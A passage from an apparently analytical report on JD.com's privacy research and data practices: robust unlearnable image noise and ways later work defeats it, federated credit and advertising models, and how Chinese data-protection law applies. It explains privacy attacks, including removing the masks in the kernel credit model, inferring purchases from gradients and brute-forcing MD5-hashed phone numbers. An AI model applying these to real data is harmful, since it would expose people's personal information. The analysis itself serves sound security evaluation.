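In the innermost maximum, an attacker changes image $x_i$, which has the label $y_i$, by $a_i$ to make the loss $\ell$ as large as possible. In the middle minimum, the protector chooses noise $u_i$ that keeps the loss low despite the attack. The outer minimum trains $g_\theta$, the network that generates the noise.

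The protective radius $\rho_u$ must be larger than the adversarial radius $\rho_a$. Otherwise the attacker can choose $a_i = -u_i$, which cancels the noise and restores the original image. In the main experiments, $\rho_a$ is at most 4/255 and $\rho_u$ is 8/255, so the protective noise changes each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

Noise from this formula alone is still fragile, because developers usually train on randomly flipped and cropped copies of each image. The researchers therefore choose noise that works well on average over random transformations $t$:

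$$\min_{\|u\|\le\rho_u}\;\mathbb E_{t}\;\max_{\|a\|\le\rho_a}\;\ell\big(g_\theta(t(x+u)+a),\,y\big)$$

The averaging is essential. Under adversarial training with radius 4/255 on CIFAR-10, noise made with it reduced accuracy from 89.51% for clean images to 48.16%, while noise made without it reduced accuracy only to 89.41%. The method is slow, though. Training the noise generator on CIFAR-10 took 22.6 hours, compared with 0.4 hours for Huang's method.

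The table shows accuracy on clean test images for models trained on fully protected data. CIFAR-100 and the ImageNet subset each have 100 classes of photographs, and the ImageNet photographs are larger. The robust noise here uses $\rho_a = 4/255$.

| Dataset | Attacker's radius | Clean data (%) | Huang's noise (%) | Robust noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 (ordinary training) | 94.66 | 13.20 | 27.09 |
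| | 2/255 | 92.37 | 71.43 | 30.69 |
| | 4/255 | 89.51 | 88.62 | 48.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0 | 76.27 | 1.60 | 10.14 |
| | 2/255 | 68.91 | 68.49 | 14.15 |
| | 4/255 | 64.50 | 63.43 | 27.10 |
| ImageNet subset | 0 | 80.66 | 1.26 | 13.74 |
| | 2/255 | 72.52 | 71.74 | 29.40 |
| | 4/255 | 66.62 | 63.40 | 41.66 |

The robust noise works much better than Huang's against adversarial training but somewhat worse against ordinary training. "Unlearnable" overstates its effect, because on the ImageNet subset, a model adversarially trained with radius 4/255 still reaches more than 60% of the accuracy it would have had if trained on clean data.

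The paper's other tests show one larger weakness, which is that noise made with one network design may not work against another. Noise made with ResNet-18 gave almost no protection against DenseNet-121, which reached 81.48% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 83.27% on clean data.

The noise also works badly when only some of the images have it. With 80% of CIFAR-10 protected and an attacker's radius of 4/255, a model trained on all the images reached 88.09% accuracy, compared with 79.41% for a model trained on only the unprotected 20%, so the protected images were still quite useful for training. At a radius of 2/255, they added nothing. Partial protection is normal on the internet, where only a few people might protect their photographs.

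### How the noise has held up

Later researchers got around the robust noise without much difficulty. *CUDA* (2023), which presents a rival protection method, reports that models trained on the protected CIFAR-10 images recovered to between 71% and 80% accuracy under other training choices, including a larger adversarial radius. The result for the larger radius is expected from the radius argument, because the protector has to guess the attacker's radius in advance and the attacker can pick a bigger one. A large radius also lowers accuracy on clean data, but evidently not enough to make the attack impractical.

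A more damaging problem is that developers often start from a pretrained model rather than from random parameters, and this standard practice can defeat the noise even when they aren't trying to. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 images with the robust noise and got 85.06% accuracy, against 86.48% on clean images. Training the same design from scratch on the protected images gave only 25.57%. A pretrained model already recognises shapes and textures, so it relies less on the noise as a shortcut. To test this explanation, the team replaced the pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time, and the protection steadily returned.

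Li and colleagues also propose a replacement called BAIT, which ties the noise to wrong labels. It held the pretrained ResNet-50 to 14.82% accuracy, but heavy image compression, which visibly degraded the images, brought accuracy back to 68.08% on a smaller pretrained network. Adversarial training also remains a problem for newer methods. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports 74.5% accuracy under it, 21.5 points below training on the original images, and calls the resulting model largely unusable. That depends on the application. Such accuracy would be poor for a commercial product, but it shows that the model learned a great deal from images meant to be unlearnable.

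Protecting only part of a dataset is also an unsolved problem. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) finds that existing methods protect less when only part of the data carries noise, and *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) analyzes this limit theoretically.

Nobody can update the noise on a photograph that other people have already copied, so the noise has to withstand every technique that attackers invent later. In their survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) find that researchers have tested most such protections only against attackers who adapt weakly or not at all, and they list no evidence of deployment for the Academy's method. I would not advise anyone to rely on this noise to publish a photograph they would otherwise keep private.

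### Portraits with blurred faces

Blurring a face removes information instead of trying to hide it from a model. *Privacy-Preserving Portrait Matting* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2021) applies this to *matting*, the task of separating a person from the background, as video-call software does. Of the four researchers, only Tao lists the Academy, and a 2022 extension, *Rethinking Portrait Matting with Privacy Preserving*, lists only the University of Sydney and Adobe. The team built P3M-10k, a dataset of about 10,000 portraits with blurred faces, and a matting model called P3M-Net. On normal portraits, P3M-Net had an error score of 9.22 after training on blurred faces and 9.06 after training on normal ones, so blurring barely raised its error. It raised the error of some older methods much more, in one case from 17.13 to 24.33. The blurring has no formal privacy guarantee, and someone who knows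 the person might still recognise their clothes, hair or surroundings. But it works for matting because the task depends on a person's outline and hardly at all on their face.

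## JD.com's data practices and Chinese data-protection law

The Academy's researchers tested DP-FedSAM and their image noise on public photographs. Other parts of JD.com were building federated systems for customer data, and had started before the Academy existed. The best-documented of these systems use *vertical federated learning*, in which organisations hold different facts about the same people. For example, a shop has records of what its customers buy, and a lender has records of whether those same people repay their loans.

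### JD Digits' credit model

In 2020 JD Digits, JD's finance and technology affiliate, announced a federated learning framework with a new algorithm for nonlinear models and a new, faster way to train on encrypted data, according to JD Tech Talk's *JD Digital Science Unveils Fast Secure Federated Learning Framework*. The papers on these techniques list JD Finance America, a different JD unit from the Academy, as an affiliation.

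Gu, Dang and colleagues (2020), in *Federated Doubly Stochastic Kernel Learning for Vertically Partitioned Data*, present the first technique. Their motivating example is a lender that wants to judge a loan application using facts held by a shop and a bank. A linear model would add up the effect of each fact separately. Their *kernel* model can also learn combinations, such as high spending being risky only for people with low savings. It has the form

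$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,\sqrt2\cos(\omega_i^\top x + b_i)$$

where $x$ holds all the facts about one person, $\omega_i$ is a list of random weights, $b_i$ is a random shift and $\alpha_i$ is a coefficient that the model learns. With just a lender and a shop, one training step works like this:

1. The lender picks a past borrower and tells the shop which one.
2. Both companies generate the same random weights from a shared seed.
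3. Each multiplies its own facts by its share of the weights and adds up the results. The shop also adds a secret random number between 0 and $2\pi$, its *mask*, and sends the masked total to the lender.
4. The lender adds its own total and takes the cosine. The shop's mask stays in, and serves as the shift $b_i$.
5. To get the model's current prediction for this borrower, the lender needs the same kind of total for every earlier set of weights, so the shop sends those too.
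6. The lender compares the prediction with whether the borrower repaid, and stores a new coefficient that reduces the error.

The method trained in 1 and 3 minutes on two public credit datasets, compared with 13 and 32 minutes for SecureBoost, a federated method based on decision trees. Gu and colleagues ran everything on one machine, so these times don't include delays between real companies.

They also claim to prove that a company that follows the rules can't work out another's data from the messages it receives. The proof shows only that the lender can't read the exact total from a single message. But the lender receives many messages and knows all the weights, and the same mask is added to every borrower's total. Suppose the shop holds one fact per person, the weight is 2, and the lender already knows that one borrower's value is 0.5. If that borrower's masked total is 4.1 and another's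 is 4.7, the difference of 0.6 comes entirely from the data, so the second borrower's value is 0.5 + 0.6/2 = 0.8. With 20 facts per person, the lender needs about 20 sets of weights to do this.

The lender can average out the masks even without knowing anyone's value. If the data is scaled to between 0 and 1 and the weights have a variance of 1, the lender could typically estimate each of a borrower's values to within about 0.02 from 10,000 messages about that borrower. The method as published therefore doesn't keep the shop's data private from a curious lender.

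The second technique uses *homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Each operation adds a little noise to the encrypted result, and the usual way of removing it is very slow. In *Faster Secure Data Mining via Distributed Homomorphic Encryption*, Li and Huang (2020) instead send the model back every few steps to a central server, which decrypts and re-encrypts it. This cut the time to train a simple digit classifier from nearly two hours to about five minutes. But the server holds the key and encrypts the original data, so it can read everything. The method therefore suits a company renting computers it doesn't trust, but two companies that want to hide their data from each other would need a third party they both trust with all of it.

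JD Tech Talk reports that JD Digits used federated learning to train a face-recognition model that accepted 99.96% of genuine users at a false-match rate of one in 100,000. The post gives no result for a model trained without the partners' data, so the figure doesn't show how much federated learning helped.

### A joint advertising model

JD's retail side built a separate system called 9N-FL. Its advertising division started work in late 2019, and DataFunTalk's *JD's Open‑Source Federated Learning Solution 9N‑FL* dates the open-source release to September 2020. The main application was a joint model with a media partner that shows JD's adverts. According to JD Tech's *Federated Learning in E‑commerce Marketing*, the model uses the media partner's tags for users' interests and JD's data on their shopping interests and whether they went on to buy.

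JD's posts leave out much of the training procedure, but *FedAds* (2023), a benchmark for this kind of model, describes the usual design:

1. The two companies match their records of the same advert views, which JD does through session IDs.
2. For each view, the media company's part of the model turns its data into a short list of numbers and sends this to JD.
3. JD combines the list with its own data and predicts the probability of a purchase.
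4. JD compares the prediction with what the customer did, then corrects its part of the model.
5. JD sends back a gradient, which tells the media company how to correct its part.

The gradient can reveal whether someone made a purchase, even though the companies exchange no browsing histories or order records. In the simplest version, each company contributes one score and the model adds them. The gradient is then $p - y$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of a purchase and $y$ is 1 for a purchase and 0 otherwise. If the model predicts 5%, the media company receives −0.95 for a buyer and +0.05 for a non-buyer. Gradients from larger models are harder to interpret, but without further protection, buyers' gradients still tend to be distinguishable from the rest.

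A JD Tech post lists several protections, including homomorphic encryption and differential privacy, but it's unclear which ones the advertising model used. The post also describes encrypted decision trees for "high-privacy domains" and "unrestricted" neural networks for large-scale work, which may mean that the large advertising models ran without encryption. JD Retail Technology's *Federated Learning and the 9NFL Platform* lists the overhead of encryption as an unsolved problem.

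The commercial results are also vague. JD Retail Technology gives the revenue gain as more than 10%, while JD Tech and DataFunTalk give more than 15%. None explains what the gain was measured against. *Vertical Federated Learning* (2022), an academic survey, repeats that the model raised all participants' income, but gives no figure. The system was probably useful to JD, but the posts are promotional and can't establish how useful.

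### JD Cloud's platform

JD Cloud sold a third system to other businesses. *How JD Cloud’s Federated Learning Platform Breaks Data Silos for AI*, a post by JD Cloud Developers, describes how each participant runs software that encrypts its model updates, which a JD gateway then passes on. The post reports that one automotive project improved model performance by 17% within two weeks.

Before training, the companies have to find the customers they share. The platform can do this with RSA encryption and random noise, so that neither side can read IDs it doesn't already have, or by comparing MD5 hashes, which are scrambled codes computed from each ID. JD Cloud Developers claim that both methods hide the customers who aren't shared, but MD5 does so only if the IDs are hard to guess. A Chinese mobile number has 11 digits and starts with 1, which leaves at most 10 billion possibilities. A modern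 graphics card can hash them all in about a second, so a company that receives plain MD5 hashes of phone numbers can recover nearly all of the numbers. Even a method that hides every unshared customer tells each company which of its customers also use the other.

JD Cloud has also worked on *trusted hardware*, where data leave their owner but a protected part of a processor handles them. Intel's *京东云与英特尔以可信计算助力 TalkingData 构建安全岛平台 提供高安全性、合规性的数据服务* describes such a system for TalkingData, a company that builds user profiles and targets adverts. As with 9N-FL, the privacy technology makes it easier to combine customer data.

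### Links to the Academy

JD's public accounts of these systems give no evidence that any of them uses the Academy's methods. The posts mention neither the Academy nor DP-FedSAM, and 9N-FL was open source two and a half years before DP-FedSAM appeared. JD could have added the method later, but the README for the 9N code, as listed in the index Ecosyste.ms, covers only scheduling, computing resources, record matching and training. The latest change the index recorded was in May 2024. DP-FedSAM is also a poor fit for these joint models because it averages updates from clients that all train the same model, whereas JD and its media partner train different parts of one model.

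JD.com's engineers were working on privacy before the company's statements on AI ethics included it. In January 2020, when work on 9N-FL had already begun, Zhou (2020) repeated his six principles in *Trustworthy AI*, and privacy was not among them. He and seven JD colleagues had added it to the list by October 2021, in the review *Trustworthy AI* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2021). China passed two major data laws between those dates. JD Digits' chief AI scientist, Bo Liefeng, was already citing European and draft Chinese data rules as reasons for federated learning in 2020, so the business units seem to have taken up privacy because of compliance and the need for partners' data.

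### What JD discloses about customer data

JD handles personal data from hundreds of millions of users, collected through shopping, logistics, finance and healthcare, according to its *2025 JD.com, Inc. ESG Report*. It uses AI for tasks including recommendations, customer service and delivery scheduling. The company names data breaches, biased algorithms and violations of privacy rules as risks that could lead to fines, compensation claims and lost customers.

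JD describes mostly ordinary security measures. Couriers see substitute phone numbers, and parcel labels hide part of the customer's details. These measures are useful because a courier is much more likely to misuse a phone number than to attack a model. JD also ties managers' pay partly to data security. It reports no privacy violations or related fines in 2025, but these are its own figures and can't rule out undetected breaches.

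JD has had at least one serious data leak. In December 2016 it confirmed that customer data circulating online appeared to have leaked through a 2013 security flaw in Struts 2, a widely used web framework. Federated learning wouldn't have prevented this, because it leaves each company's database in place.

### The main laws

Three Chinese statutes govern most of JD.com's data practices. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, covers the security of networks and the data on them. An amendment that took effect on 1 January 2026 added a provision on AI and raised the maximum fines. The Data Security Law of 2021 covers all data, personal or not, with stricter rules for data that matter to national security or the economy. The Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), also from 2021, gives individuals rights over their data and allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of a company's annual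 turnover.

Since May 2025, a company that handles the personal information of more than 10 million people has had to audit its compliance with data-protection law at least every two years. Regulations in force since January 2025 define a large platform partly by size, with a minimum of 50 million registered users or 10 million monthly active users. JD is well above both thresholds. PIPL already requires the biggest platforms to set up an independent supervisory body made up mainly of outsiders, and regulators published draft rules in late 2025 that would define this and other duties in more detail.

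None of the three statutes mentions federated learning. CAICT's *联邦学习场景应用研究报告* (2022), a report on uses of the technology, argues that the 2021 laws created more room for data to circulate. CAICT wrote it with companies including Baidu and Tongdun, which have a commercial interest in that reading. How the statutes apply to federated learning depends on four questions that they leave partly open.

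### Are model updates personal information?

PIPL defines personal information as any information related to an identified or identifiable person, excluding anonymised information. A broad reading would cover a model update computed from one person's data, even if it looks like a meaningless list of numbers, while a narrow reading would cover the update only if the company receiving it could realistically identify someone from it.

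In 2015, before PIPL existed, the Nanjing Intermediate People's Court took something like the narrow view when it ruled for Baidu against a woman who had seen adverts based on her searches. The court held that search records linked to a browser cookie weren't personal information, because Baidu couldn't tell who she was. PIPL's wording is broader, and JD usually knows who its customers are.

The answer probably depends on the type of update:

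- **Joint advertising models.** The companies attach each message to a matched advert view, and the gradient can reveal a purchase. If either company can link the view to an account, this looks like personal information even on the narrow reading.
- **One person's phone.** An update from a single phone is also likely to count if the server knows whose phone it is, since attackers can sometimes reconstruct the data behind it.
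- **A company with many customers.** An update averaged over thousands of people is harder to classify. It depends on whether anyone could extract a particular person's data.

JD Digits' kernel model is unusual because the lender computes each coefficient from one borrower's record and stores it under that record's number, so the finished model is partly a list of numbers about individual borrowers.

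### Does adding noise make data anonymous?

Under PIPL, personal information is anonymised only if, after processing, it cannot be used to identify a specific person and cannot be restored to its original form. Data that could still be used to identify someone with the help of additional information are *de-identified*, and they remain personal information.

If this standard is read literally, no differentially private method accurate enough to be useful meets it, because some leakage always remains possible. China's 2019 national guide to de-identification fits this strict reading, since it lists differential privacy as a de-identification technique. The opposing argument is that "impossible" must mean impossible by any realistic means, because otherwise even a published average might not be anonymous and the exemption would be pointless.

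The looser reading seems more workable, but it still wouldn't cover everything that contains noise. A final model with a client-level $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 would have a good case, while DP-FedSAM's much larger budgets would make its case weak. JD Digits' masks fail on either reading if the lender can remove them. The noise in unlearnable examples is irrelevant here, because people can still recognise the face in the photograph.

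### Does federated training need consent?

China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) covers the use and processing of personal information as well as its transfer, so a company needs a legal basis to train a model on its own customer records even if those records never leave its systems.

Consent is the most obvious legal basis for training models on customer data. PIPL has no general exception for a company's "legitimate interests", which European companies often rely on. It allows processing that is necessary for a contract with the customer, such as using an address to deliver a parcel, but training an advertising model with a media company isn't necessary for that contract. A company might argue that improving its own recommendations is part of the service, though the same argument is less plausible for a partner's adverts. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also require consent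 or another legal basis for personal information in training data.

The partner may also need its own permission. When one company provides personal information to another that will use it for its own purposes, PIPL requires *separate consent*, which the customer gives specifically for that sharing. Companies can argue that federated learning avoids this requirement because they exchange only model updates. That argument is weak for the advertising model, since the partners also match records and may exchange messages about identifiable people. They could instead call themselves joint handlers, who decide together how to use the data, but they would then be jointly liable for harm to customers and would probably still need separate consent.

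Other duties apply whatever the legal basis for training. Face data, medical records and financial accounts are sensitive personal information, and a company that relies on consent to use them must obtain that consent separately. Companies must let customers refuse personalised marketing or choose a version that doesn't use their characteristics. If an automated decision, such as a loan refusal, has a major effect on someone, they can ask for an explanation and reject the decision if the system alone made it.

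Federated learning does help with another requirement, to use no more data than the purpose needs. It's a reasonable security measure, but JD Cloud Developers overstate its effect when they present it as "ensuring compliance".

### What does deletion require of a trained model?

Under PIPL, a company must delete personal information when it no longer needs the information or when the person withdraws consent, among other cases. Deleting a database record is easier than changing the models trained on it, and PIPL doesn't specify whether the company must also change the models.

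Withdrawing consent doesn't invalidate earlier processing, so on one reading a company could keep a lawfully trained model as it is, provided it leaves the person out of future training. A stricter reading treats a model as personal information if someone can still extract the person's data from it. Keeping the model in use would then be new processing without consent.

When deletion is technically difficult, PIPL lets a company keep personal information, but the company must stop all processing except storage and necessary security measures. If this exception applied to a model, the company could keep a copy but couldn't run it. On the stricter reading, the cost of retraining therefore would not justify continuing to use the model.

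Approximate unlearning could be an alternative to retraining if regulators accepted it, but the Academy's MCMC method would be a poor choice because it left much of the deleted data detectable. Strong client-level differential privacy might work better, because the model would retain little about any one customer. Retraining is still the safest option when the model clearly reveals someone's data. Retraining a joint model would require the partner's cooperation, since JD can't retrain the partner's half alone.

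China's E-Commerce Law requires platforms to keep transaction records for at least three years, so JD may have to keep an order record that a customer wants deleted. It could still stop using that record for training.

### Access by the state

Besides these duties to individuals, companies have duties to the state. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical support to the police and state security agencies when those agencies protect national security or investigate crime. The Data Security Law requires organisations to cooperate when the agencies need data for the same purposes. The agencies must go through "strict" approval procedures, which the law doesn't specify.

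The Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) applies to state bodies. They must act within their legal powers, and they must normally notify the people concerned unless doing so would obstruct their work. Someone might therefore never learn that the police had obtained their records from JD.

The Academy's techniques don't prevent state access to JD's data. Federated learning keeps the raw records with each company, where the authorities can still request them. It may avoid the need for one central database covering several companies, which makes bulk collection less convenient, but an agency with the power to approach each company can get the same data. Differential privacy and unlearning affect only the model, not the order history that JD has to keep. A customer worried about state access would be better protected if JD collected less data, or encrypted it with keys JD doesn't hold,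 which is impractical for a shop that needs to know what to deliver and where.
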